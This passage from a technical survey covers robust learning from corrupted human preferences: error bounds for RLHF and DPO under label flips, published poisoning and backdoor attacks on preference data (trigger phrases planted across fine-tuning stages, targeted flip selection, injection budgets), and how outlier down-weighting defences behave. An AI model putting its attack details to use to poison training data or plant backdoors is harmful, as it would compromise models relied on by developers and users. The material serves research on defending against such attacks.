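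A reinforcement learning method that itself tolerates corruption then uses the fitted reward to choose a policy, the rule by which the model picks its responses. Under uniform coverage with ξ at least 5ε, the fitted weights θ̂ and the true weights θ* satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · (ε/ξ) · exp( 2L + √log(1/(2δε)) )

where C is a constant and L bounds the size of the features. The square-root term grows so slowly that the error is almost proportional to ε. The theorem wouldn't apply to the 20 comparisons with a feature for each topic, even leaving aside how few they are. With ξ at 1/5, it covers contamination of at most 4%.

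Trimming can discard honest labels even when it improves the estimate, as a simpler model that uses only the length of an answer shows. On the clean sample, with 15 labels for long answers and five for short ones, the method drops two of the short labels and estimates the share for long answers at 15/18, or 83%, when the truth is 75%. If the attacker has flipped two labels, the counts are 13 and seven, and trimming gives 13/18, or 72%, which is better than the 65% from an ordinary fit. But the model can't distinguish between the seven short labels, five of which are honest. If it breaks the tie at random, 1.4 of the two labels it rejects are honest on average. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the error in the reward but doesn't restrict whose labels are dropped.

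The guarantees get worse as coverage weakens. H is the number of steps in a trajectory, which is 1 if a whole response counts as a single action. The last two columns show only the dependence on ε.

| What the data cover | Bound on the lost reward, up to constants | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction, to degree ξ | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · ε, almost | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The target policy's directions, measured by a relative condition number α | H²d·√(αε) + H^(5/4)·d^(3/4)·(αε)^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
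| The target policy's average features, measured by a coverage ratio ν | ν·H²·d^(3/2)·√ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the middle row, halving the loss requires reducing corruption by a factor of sixteen. Without uniform coverage, several different rewards may fit the data about equally well, so Mandal and colleagues use pessimism. They collect all the rewards whose likelihood is close to the best fit and look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. Their first method has the slow fourth-root rate because it can only obtain the best policy's value under a given reward, and has to estimate from many such values which way to adjust the reward. A second method also obtains the direction, which improves the rate to √ε under the third coverage condition.

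These results all concern linear rewards, and Mandal and colleagues have tested theirs only in a simulated grid world. They name fine-tuning a language model as a challenge for future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to several interacting agents at similar rates in ε. Nika and colleagues say they know of no robust likelihood methods beyond generalized linear models, a family that includes Bradley–Terry with linear rewards, and a neural reward model is well outside it.

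### When the attacker can only flip labels

An attacker who can change the labels but not the prompts or responses is easier to handle, and trimming may be unnecessary. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study an adaptive adversary who reads the dataset and then sets up to a fraction ε of the labels however they like. Their estimator also handles labels randomized for privacy. Without that randomization, it reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood with a cap on the size of the weights.

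The reason it works takes only a few lines. With features scaled so that no comparison's feature difference is longer than 1, flipping a label shifts that comparison's gradient by a vector of length at most 1, whatever the current weights. A share ε of flips therefore shifts the average gradient by at most ε. How far this moves the fitted weights depends on how sharply the loss curves. Under uniform coverage the curvature is at least γξ, where

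γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B))

and B is the largest log-odds the model may assign. Apart from sampling noise, then, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

ε/(γξ)

The factor 1/γ is about 5 if the log-odds stay within 1, and about 22 if they can reach 3. Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier version of the Mandal proof wrongly left this factor out. The 2026 version includes a term that grows exponentially with L.

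When each topic has its own feature, the ratio ε/ξ is the share of the labels on the rarest topic that the attacker can flip. For the 20 comparisons, it is 0.10/0.20, or one half, which matches two of the four gift labels.

In this setting, ordinary fitting depends on ε at least as favourably as trimming does, and it rejects nobody's feedback. This is a fairly strong argument against using outlier rejection to defend against label flips, at least in linear models with good coverage. The theory justifies trimming when the attacker can also falsify the content of the comparisons.

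When the data lack uniform coverage, Zhou and colleagues obtain an error of order √ε. In that setting, a pessimistic version of RLHF needs data that cover the policy it is meant to match, while DPO needs data that cover every policy it could produce, which is often a much stronger requirement. Their DPO result also applies to rDPO, whose error under adaptive flips contains a term that doesn't vanish however much data the developer collects. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) has since tightened the corruption bounds for existing offline algorithms.

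### Damage that no algorithm can prevent

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order H·d·ε in a linear problem with d features. The result applies to learning from numerical rewards rather than comparisons.

Their argument generalizes the slice attack. Suppose the data cover d separate combinations of situation and action, so at least one combination makes up no more than 1/d of the dataset. The attacker uses the whole corruption budget there, so the corrupted share of that combination is dε, and its average reward can appear dε higher than it is. If a rival action's true reward lies halfway between the first action's real and apparent rewards, the learner can't tell whether the data are honest and the first action is better, or the data are corrupted and the rival is better. Whichever it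 assumes, it loses dε/2 in reward per step in one of the two cases.

The guarantee weakens as the number of features, d, grows, even if the attacker is oblivious, corrupts only the rewards, and faces a learner who chose which data to collect. Robust estimates of a single mean don't degrade with dimension like this, but here the learner effectively has to estimate d quantities from one pooled dataset, and the attacker can target any of them. Once d reaches 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of contaminated data, nothing useful is guaranteed. At 1% contamination, that threshold is 100 features, and the last layer of a language model has thousands.

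The theorem is about rewards, but the argument adapts to preference labels in a simple case. Suppose one prompt has d candidate responses. The response that appears in the fewest comparisons appears in at most 2/d of them. Suppose the other responses all have the same reward, and this one's reward is either higher or lower by a small amount s. It then wins a share of about 1/2 + s/4 of its comparisons in the first case and 1/2 − s/4 in the second. An adversary can make one case look like the other by flipping a share s/2 of those labels, which changes at most s/d of the dataset. An adversary with a budget of ε can therefore hide a difference of about dε, and the developer loses that much reward in one of the two cases.

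This fits the upper bound for label flips. With features of length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 1/d, so ε/ξ is at least dε. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that ε/ξ is the best possible rate for labels.

A bound on average reward can also look reassuring even when one group does very badly. If the attacker reverses the model's behaviour only on gifts, the average reward over the five topics falls by just a fifth as much as the reward for people asking about gifts.

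### Why the developer has to know ε

Trimmed likelihood and pessimism both need ε as an input. Pessimism uses it to set how many rewards to consider. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that an algorithm can do without ε if coverage is full, and the ordinary maximum likelihood fit above never uses it. They also show that without full coverage, no algorithm can both converge to the best covered choice on clean data and remain robust on corrupted data, unless the user specifies which kind of data it has.

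The proof uses two options. Option 1 appears in a share ε of the records, with an average recorded reward of 1. Option 2 makes up the rest and averages 1/2. If the data are clean, option 1 is better. But an attacker with budget ε could have rewritten every record of option 1, whose true reward might be 0. An algorithm that chooses correctly on clean data has to pick option 1, so it loses 1/2 when the data have been corrupted this way.

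The same dilemma arises with comparisons. Suppose only two of the 20 comparisons were about gifts, both favoured the short answer, and the model gave long answers by default. A developer who knows that the data are clean should follow those two comparisons, but one who knows that an attacker may have changed two comparisons has good reason to disregard them and keep the default. No rule based only on the dataset can do both. If there was no attack, the cautious developer has discarded the only honest feedback about gifts.

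Collecting new data can help, because the developer can ask for more comparisons on the topic in doubt. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse this kind of learning with one new comparison per round and at most C flipped labels in total. The flips add a loss proportional to d·C over the whole run, so if C stays fixed, the average damage per round shrinks as the run gets longer. But an attacker who controls a constant share of the annotators can flip more labels as the run continues, so the average damage need not shrink.

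Developers with a fixed dataset usually have to guess how much of it is contaminated. The Trim-K defence of Yang and colleagues also assumes a known upper bound on the number of flips. A high guess harms honest minorities here, as it does with rDPO. If the developer of the length-only model allowed for 25% contamination, trimmed likelihood would drop five of the 20 comparisons. On the clean sample, those five would be all the labels from people who preferred the short answer.

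## Poisoning attacks on RLHF and DPO

Data poisoning means corrupting training data to change how the trained model behaves. Researchers have tried it on RLHF and DPO, with reported success rates ranging from almost zero to 100%. Most of these experiments ran without a defence, so they show what corrupted comparisons can do to a model but give little evidence about what happens to honest comparisons when a developer rejects outliers.

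### Who could corrupt the data

Four groups can get at preference data, and they control different parts of a comparison.

| Who | Prompt | Responses | Label | Sees the rest of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | rarely | no | yes | rarely |
| User rating answers in a product | yes | no | yes | no |
| Supplier of a dataset | yes | yes | yes | only its own part |
| Platform that runs the training | yes | yes | yes | yes |

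In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) regard the malicious annotator, who can change only labels, as the most realistic attacker on preference data. The training platform has the most power, but most work on poisoning assumes that developers can trust it.

An attacker's choice of comparisons matters as much as their number. In the earlier example of 1,400 comparisons, the attacker reversed the majority preference in a slice of 100 by flipping 70 of its labels. An annotator who handles a random 5% of that dataset would see only about five comparisons from the slice, far too few to overturn a 90–10 majority. A user who keeps asking about gifts, a supplier whose dataset covers that topic, or an annotator hired for it is more dangerous, because they can choose their comparisons. Kusaka and colleagues let their attacker read the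 whole labelled dataset before choosing which labels to flip. Few real annotators could do this.

### What attackers change, and what they want

Some attackers flip labels on existing comparisons, while others inject comparisons they have written. An injected comparison doesn't need a false label. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that handle both images and text, in which the preferred response is actually better but the attacker alters the image in ways people can't see. Every label would pass a human check, so a correct label doesn't prove that a comparison is harmless.

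The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, change its behaviour on a particular subject, or plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor does what the attacker wants when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and behaves normally otherwise.

Honest feedback hinders some of these goals more than others. To change how a model answers questions about gifts, the attacker has to outweigh the honest labels on gifts, so getting those labels rejected would help directly. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose a trigger that appears in no honest comparison, and so supply every comparison that contains it. This is probably one reason backdoors need so little data. It also means that a successful backdoor is weak evidence of whether an attacker could get honest comparisons rejected.

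### Each label flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, work out which labels an attacker should flip to push DPO toward a chosen policy. They assume a log-linear model, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. Let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The gradient of a comparison with margin m is then

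−β · σ(−m) · v

Flipping the label reverses the signs of both m and v, which gives

+β · σ(m) · v

Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly β·v. This change doesn't depend on the margin, so it is the same at every stage of training. In the necklace example, where the margin was 2, a flip replaces a weight of 0.12 in one direction with a weight of 0.88 in the other, a total change of 1. At a margin of −4, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02, again a total change of 1.

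Because the shift is constant, an attacker can calculate the effect of every flip before training begins. The attacker picks a target policy and calculates g, the gradient of the honest data at that target, which measures how strongly the honest comparisons would pull the model away. The attack succeeds exactly if the flipped comparisons satisfy

sum of β·v = −g

For example, the gift labels in the dataset of 20 comparisons were split 3–1 for the long answer, and the attacker wanted the model to favour the short one. Suppose gifts have their own feature, β is 1, there is no extra penalty on the weights, and the target is a 25% share for the long answer. At that target, each of the three labels for the long answer pulls its share upward with a weight of 0.75, and the one label for the short answer pulls it downward with a weight of 0.25. The net upward pull is 2. Each flip reduces this by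 1, so the attacker needs two flips, which turn the 3–1 split into 1–3.

With hundreds of features, the shifts point in many directions and may not add up to the required vector. Deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general. Yang and colleagues prove some limits on the attacker. If no response's feature vector is longer than 1, an exact attack needs at least |g|/(2β) flips, where |g| is the length of g. The attack also gets harder when the comparisons are more varied. If each flip shifts the gradient by at most 1, and the cosine between any two shifts is at most 0.2 in size, ten flips can cancel a pull of at most √(10 + 0.2 × 90), or about 5.3, compared with 10 if the shifts all pointed the same way.

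They tested two search methods, with no defence in place, on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit, using features from a small frozen language model. With 50 comparisons and seven flips, both methods found all seven and no others. The resulting policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean data. But they had built the target from a known set of seven flips, so a solution had to exist. The test shows that the methods can find such a set, but not that an attacker can reach any policy they like.

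Yang and colleagues also tried a harder target in their work on Trim-K. Using 160,000 SHP comparisons, they tried to move DPO to the mirror image of the clean solution, on the other side of the starting point. They flipped 48,000 labels (30%), and DPO ended 30.7 away from the clean solution in parameter space, compared with 40.3 for the target. They describe 30% as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what real attackers control.

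For a neural network, a flip still shifts the gradient by β times a vector, but the vector changes during training. An attacker can calculate that vector at the target, but this no longer guarantees that training will end there.

### Cheaper flips are easier to spot

Kusaka and colleagues show that an attacker can often get the same result with fewer label flips. When a reward model is linear in fixed features, the labels affect its fit only through one total per feature. A dataset usually has many more comparisons than the model has features, so many different sets of labels produce the same reward. An attacker can therefore start from any successful attack and solve a convex optimization problem to find an equivalent one with the least total change to the labels. In their experiments, this reduced the number of flips most when the model had few features relative to the number of comparisons.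 The theory is somewhat idealized because it assumes the attacker can change a label's probability by any fraction.

Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length. Flipping one comparison whose responses differ by 300 words then has the same effect as flipping ten whose responses differ by 30 words. The single flip changes fewer labels, but its margin under the clean model is ten times as negative as that of each smaller flip, so a rule that rejects labels strongly at odds with that model would drop it first. An attacker who expected such a rule might prefer the ten smaller flips. The theory of Kusaka and colleagues counts the flips an attack needs but doesn't include a defender who rejects any of them.

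### How many comparisons an attacker must inject

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who adds comparisons to n honest ones. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and can write a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. The analysis includes no defence.

The answer depends on how hard one injected comparison can pull. Suppose the target model agrees with its label by a margin of x. Its weight in the gradient is σ(−x), and its feature difference contributes a factor of x, so its pull is proportional to

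x · σ(−x) = x / (1 + e^x)

The pull is weak when x is small, because the two responses hardly differ in the relevant direction, and when x is large, because the target model already ranks the responses as the label does and the weight is close to zero. It is strongest at x ≈ 1.28, where it equals 0.278, so the attacker needs about 3.6 comparisons for each unit of pull from the honest data.

At a margin of 1.28, the target model gives the injected label a probability of 78%, so once the attack has worked, the injected comparisons look like ordinary majority opinions. Judging outliers by the finished model would give no reason to reject them. However, a check for duplicates would catch them, because the construction uses many copies of one comparison.

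For RLHF with one response per prompt, Nika and colleagues prove that the attacker needs at most about

(λs² + 2ns) / 0.278

injected comparisons, where s is the length of the target's vector of reward weights and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With s and λ both equal to 1 and 200,000 honest comparisons, that is 1.4 million. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker needs a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to the dataset. But the formula gives a number that is enough, and a much smaller attack might also work.

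The lower bound is for DPO. Leaving out rounding and an allowance for error, it is

λD² / 0.278 − n

where D is the distance between the parameters of the target and those of the reference model. This bound gets weaker as honest data accumulate. With λ = 1 and 200,000 honest comparisons, it says nothing unless D is above about 236. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become empty, but expect real targets to be far from the reference model. For a large dataset, then, the theory doesn't rule out a small attack.

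They also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference model. In most experiments with language models, DPO has been easier to poison than RLHF.

### Poison spread over several training stages

Before preference learning, developers usually fine-tune a model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both stages in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data contained 4,500 examples of refusing a harmful request. In some of these examples, they added a trigger phrase to the prompt and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. In the preference data, they added the phrase to randomly chosen comparisons and swapped which answer was labeled as preferred. They then examined how the final model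 answered new harmful requests containing the trigger.

Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) produced harmful answers to over 90% of triggered requests right after SFT. Training on clean preferences then brought the rate close to zero. When the preference data was also poisoned, the backdoor returned. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Harmful answers to triggered requests |
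|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a poisoning budget of 1.5% between the stages works better than using it all in one. However, the percentages refer to datasets of different kinds and sizes, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples, so the experiment isn't a fair comparison of equal budgets. It does show that a small amount of earlier poison reduces the amount needed for a later attack.

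They also tested RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect alone. When combined with poison in 2% of the refusals, the attack largely succeeded in the larger models, but not in the smallest. The SFT poison probably helps because it makes harmful answers more common, and PPO can reinforce only answers that a model already produces at least occasionally. Nika and colleagues assume that the policy is optimized perfectly, which leaves out this obstacle and may explain why RLHF looks easier to attack in their analysis.

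A clean DPO stage between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO largely removed the backdoor, and the reward model couldn't restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO was more likely to persist through PPO.

Sanderson and colleagues used no filter, so an attacker had no defence to anticipate. But the clean preference data acted as a defence, even though none of it contained the trigger. An attacker who had planted a backdoor during SFT would therefore benefit if a rule rejected honest comparisons about safety, though the experiments didn't test this.

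Clean preference data don't always have this effect. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports an attack on a model's reasoning data, followed by DPO on 10,000 clean comparisons of mathematical solutions. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model got worse at its ordinary tasks. The results may differ because Sanderson and colleagues used comparisons about harmlessness, which directly oppose harmful answers.

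### Earlier attacks and what later work changed

The first attacks targeted reward models. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to promote or demote a chosen outcome, and in the most extreme case succeeded every time with 0.3% of the data poisoned. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed RankPoison, which chose flips that would make a language model write longer answers without noticeably weakening its safety training. According to Kusaka and colleagues, existing defences gave only limited protection in both lines of work. Neither established how few flips would have been enough, a question the newer theory addresses.

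*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) selected comparisons by their DPO score, which is essentially the margin under a model trained on clean data. Flipping the highest-scoring comparisons planted a backdoor with as little as 0.5% of the data, while attacks on PPO needed at least 4%. Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests a different reason why this works. In a log-linear model, the size of a flip's effect depends on the difference in features, not on the margin itself. A large margin helps identify influential flips mainly because it tends to occur with a large feature difference. A rule based on a clean model's margins would also rank these flips as the most suspicious.

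PoisonBench, a benchmark by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), lets researchers compare many models under the same attacks. Some attacks make a model mention a particular company or person, and others make it less helpful or honest when a trigger appears. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. An attack's effect had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data, and even a small share could noticeably change a model's behaviour.

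### Why published success rates differ so much

Part of the variation comes from how researchers measure success. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts the PoisonBench training pipeline and poisons 10% of the comparisons for DPO, with no filter in place. After training, a Pythia model favoured the planted response in 98.7% of the pairs tested, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. The gap may arise because DPO trains a model to rank one response above another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write the higher-ranked one.

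The effect of an attack also depends heavily on which comparisons are flipped. In the SHP experiments by Yang and colleagues, 48,000 targeted flips moved the undefended DPO policy about seven times as far from the clean policy as the same number of random flips did. Tests with random flips can therefore greatly understate what a careful attacker could do with the same number of flips.

The amount of data an attacker must poison also depends on the attacker's goal. A target far from what honest data support takes more flips to reach, while few honest comparisons directly oppose a backdoor with a rare trigger. The model also matters, as the PPO attack's failure on the smallest Qwen model shows. Poisoning budgets are hard to compare because a share of 1% may refer to all comparisons or only to those on one subject.

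### What happened when a defence was present

The SHP experiments are the most informative here because they tested several defences on the same attacked data. These included rDPO, using the true flip rate of 30%, and Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss. The table shows the KL divergence between each final policy and the one trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference.

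| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest possible impact | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

rDPO worked as its theory predicts when the flips were random. But when the attacker chose which labels to flip, both defences left the model further from the clean policy than no defence did. The attacker didn't need to know about the defences, because the experimenters finalised the flips before training any of the defended models.

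Yang and colleagues suggest that Dr. DPO fails because the model starts to fit the flipped labels. Honest comparisons that contradict those labels would then have a high loss, so Dr. DPO would give them less weight. An attacker would want this kind of failure, but the experiment doesn't show that it happened, because nobody reported the weights of the honest comparisons. rDPO did about equally badly even though it never gives a comparison less weight for disagreeing with the model, so losing honest feedback can't be the only way for a defence to backfire.

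Trim-K, which removes the comparisons whose flips could have the largest impact, is the only method for which we can count the honest comparisons lost. Of the 48,000 comparisons it removed under the targeted attack, 20,232 had flipped labels and 27,768 were honest. The honest ones made up 58% of the removals and about a quarter of all honest comparisons. Even after these removals, Trim-K without an added penalty on the weights ended slightly further from the clean policy than plain DPO. The attack didn't cause the removals, though, because Trim-K ignores labels when it ranks comparisons and would have removed the same 48,000 if no labels had been flipped.

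None of these experiments measured how many additional honest comparisons a rule rejects because of an attack. Sanderson and colleagues had no filter that could reject any, and the SHP tests measured only how far the final policy moved. To measure this, an experimenter would have to run the same rule with and without the attack and check which honest comparisons it keeps each time.

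## What down-weighting rules do to a comparison the model disagrees with

If a comparison has a margin of −3, the current model gives its label a probability of about 5%, so the label may well be a flip. It may also come from one of the 5% of honest annotators who, by the model's estimate, would choose that way. DPO gives the comparison a weight of σ(3), or 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

Down-weighting rules give less weight to a comparison the model disagrees with. R3M caps the weight, Hölder-DPO lets it fall to zero, ROPO can drop the comparison, and RW-DPO, PLC-DPO and FA-DPO can train on the opposite label. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that discounts single tokens instead of whole comparisons. The paper analyses random flips and ambiguous pairs, not an attacker who has seen the data.

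### From a capped weight to a reversed label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced R3M. They give every comparison its own correction δ, which they add to the margin, and charge a penalty of λ for each unit of correction. For a fixed reward model, the best correction is

δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0 )

With λ = 0.3, the logarithm is 0.85, so a comparison with a margin of −3 gets a correction of 3.85. Its corrected margin is 0.85, and its weight is σ(−0.85) = 0.3. The correction lifts every lower margin to the same point, so the rule amounts to

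weight = min( σ(−m), λ )

A comparison that the model disagrees with keeps a vote of 0.3, however strong the disagreement. When λ is below one half, the cap also limits the votes of some comparisons that the model mildly agrees with, here those with margins between 0 and 0.85.

In Hölder-DPO, the weight fades. Fujisawa and colleagues replace DPO's logarithm with powers of p = σ(m), the probability that the model gives the label:

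loss = −(1 + γ)·p^γ + γ·p^(1+γ)

Apart from a constant factor, the first term, which measures the fit to the data, has the weight

p^γ · (1 − p)

This is DPO's weight multiplied by p^γ. With their default γ of 2, the weight is 0.047² × 0.95, or about 0.002, at a margin of −3, and about 0.000006 at −6. Statisticians call such a loss redescending, because a data point's influence returns to zero as the point gets more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, cDPO and rDPO all lack this property.

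The second term of the loss multiplies the weight by another 1 − p. This barely changes the weight at a margin of −3, but it sharply reduces the weight of labels the model confidently agrees with. With γ = 2, the resulting weight is proportional to p²(1 − p)², which is the same at margins of 3 and −3. Hölder-DPO therefore learns mostly from comparisons the model is unsure about.

ROPO combines a lower weight with outright removal. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, use the weight

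4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−m) · (1 + α·σ(m))

With the method's usual α of 14, a comparison's weight peaks at 1 near a margin of −0.14 and falls to 0.39 at −3. It levels off at about 0.25, so the formula alone never reduces the weight to zero. Between rounds of training, however, a filter drops the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss, which are those with the lowest margins. A comparison at −3 is therefore dropped unless at least a fifth of the dataset has lower margins.

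Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may discard important prompts, such as one meant to counter occupational discrimination in the model. To compensate, they have the current model write new responses to each dropped prompt. They pair these with the original responses, label the new ones as worse, and add the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This restores the prompt but not the annotator's choice between the two original responses.

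RW-DPO and FA-DPO can reverse a label. Both treat the label as correct with a probability w, so the chance of observing it is w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p). The resulting weight in the gradient is

(2w − 1) · p · (1 − p) / [ w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p) ]

At w = 1 this is DPO's weight. It is zero at one half and negative below that.

In RW-DPO, w depends on the margin. Luo and colleagues first run plain DPO on all the labels and divide each margin by a robust estimate of the spread of all margins. If the standardized margin z is above −c, where c is a cut chosen by the developer, w stays at exactly 1. Below the cut, w falls over repeated passes. With a saturation weight s, each update can be written as

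k = (e^c − 1) · (1 − log w / log s), or 0 once w is at or below s

new w = k / [ (1 + k)·(1 − e^z) ], but at most 1

The table describes a comparison whose standardized margin stays at −3, with a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3. The gradient weights are calculated with the ordinary margin also set to −3.

| Pass | Reliability weight w | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0.95 |
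| 1 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.05 |

At pass 6, w falls below the saturation weight, and the next update sets it to zero. The comparison has had little influence since the first pass, which cuts its weight from 0.95 to 0.04. The reversed label adds little at first because it already matches the model's prediction. But if other comparisons pulled the margin back to zero before the next update of w, the reversed label would push against them with a weight of 0.5.

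FA-DPO, described in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), instead estimates w by predicting the flip probability, 1 − w, with a logistic regression on features of the pair. These features include the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model, and their implied rewards. At a margin of −3, a predicted flip probability of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.06, and a probability of 0.7 gives −0.03.

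FA-DPO's flip prediction uses features that don't change if the two responses swap places. Pairs with the same features therefore get the same flip probability, whichever response the annotator chose. When that probability is 0.7, FA-DPO reverses the label whether its margin is +3 or −3.

PLC-DPO divides each comparison among three possibilities: the label is clean, flipped or a tie. Cho and colleagues compute a standardized margin, z, by subtracting a running average from the margin and dividing by a running standard deviation. With equal starting weights and all temperatures at 1, the shares are proportional to e^z for clean, e^(−z) for flipped and e^(−|z|) for tied. They use these shares to weight the DPO loss, its reverse and a loss that shrinks the margin, then blend the result with plain DPO.

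If the average margin is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a comparison with a margin of −3 counts as 99.5% flipped. With a maximum correction strength of 0.95, its final weight is 0.01, because the remaining DPO term slightly outweighs the reversed one.

Subtracting the average margin can push the model away from a label it agrees with. Suppose the average margin has risen to 2, and a comparison has a margin of +1. The model assigns its label a probability of 73%, but z is −1, so the comparison counts as 79% flipped. In the same setting its weight is about −0.31, which pushes the model away from that label. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO avoids this because it doesn't subtract the average.

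The rules differ in other ways when the model disagrees more mildly with a comparison. The next table uses an assumed margin spread of 1. The pattern within a row matters more than its overall scale, since a developer can compensate for the scale by changing the learning rate.

| Rule | Margin +2 | Margin 0 | Margin −1 | Margin −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| R3M, λ = 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
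| Hölder-DPO, data term, γ = 2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| ROPO, α = 14, before the filter | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| FA-DPO, flip probability 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| RW-DPO, cut 1, after the last pass | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | −0.05 |

Many honest comparisons that the model disagrees with have a margin of −1. RW-DPO gives these full weight, while the data term of Hölder-DPO gives them less than half the weight it gives a pair with a margin of 0. At a margin of −3, RW-DPO reduces the weight more than Hölder-DPO does.

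### The model that judges the labels also learned from them

None of these rules has a trusted set of labels to compare against. R3M and Hölder-DPO measure each comparison against the model being trained. ROPO ranks comparisons by their loss under the current model, and PLC-DPO also uses a running average of that model's margins. RW-DPO starts from a complete DPO run on the suspect data. FA-DPO alternates between fitting its policy and its flip predictor, both to the same labels.

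A comparison's margin, such as −3, therefore depends on the reference fit as well as on the comparison. If corrupted labels shift that fit, they also shift the margins of honest comparisons.

Luo and colleagues point out that reversing every label in the dataset and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged. A model that treats all the labels as correct can therefore fit as well as one that treats them all as wrong, and the likelihood alone can't favor either. RW-DPO leans toward treating labels as correct only because it penalizes treating them as wrong and starts from the DPO solution.

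Cho and colleagues likewise warn that PLC-DPO may reinforce the model's early errors. They train with plain DPO for the first 7% of the steps and then phase in the corrections. When they extended this warm-up to 30% on data with a fifth of the labels flipped, the method ranked flipped labels about as well as before, and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. The flips in that test were random, so the model had no consistent wrong preference to learn during warm-up.

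### What the proofs assume about the attacker

R3M's theory needs corrupted labels to be rare. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned reward, averaged over the dataset, is at most of order

(s + K) / n

where s is the number of corrupted labels, K is the number of combinations of prompt and response, and n is the number of comparisons. The error vanishes if s grows more slowly than n. An attacker who keeps control of 5% of the data breaks this premise, because s/n then stays at 0.05 however much data the developer collects.

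The theorem also assumes that corruption shifts a label's log-odds by a bounded amount and that the label is still random, so it doesn't cover an adaptive attacker who chooses the label directly.

Another problem is that the theorem uses a penalty of 1/n, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the weight formula above. No comparison's weight ever reaches 1, so every correction stays at zero and the method is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. Because the theorem covers a fit with no outlier handling, it doesn't show that R3M's cap helps.

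For Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues prove that a flipped label's influence vanishes as the true model's disagreement with it grows. This result applies to a very small amount of contamination near the clean fit. To cover heavier contamination and estimate its rate, they also assume that the true model assigns very low probability to flipped labels, so that the average of p^γ over the flips is close to zero.

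How well down-weighting suppresses flipped labels depends on which labels the attacker flips. With γ = 2, a flip to the less popular side gets a weight of 0.002 where the true log-odds are 3, 0.07 where they are 1, and 0.25 on an even pair. An attacker can therefore keep more influence by flipping labels on closely split questions, where it also takes the fewest flips to change the majority. Down-weighting also suppresses some honest labels. Where the log-odds are 3, one honest label in 20 favors the less popular side and looks just as unlikely as a flip.

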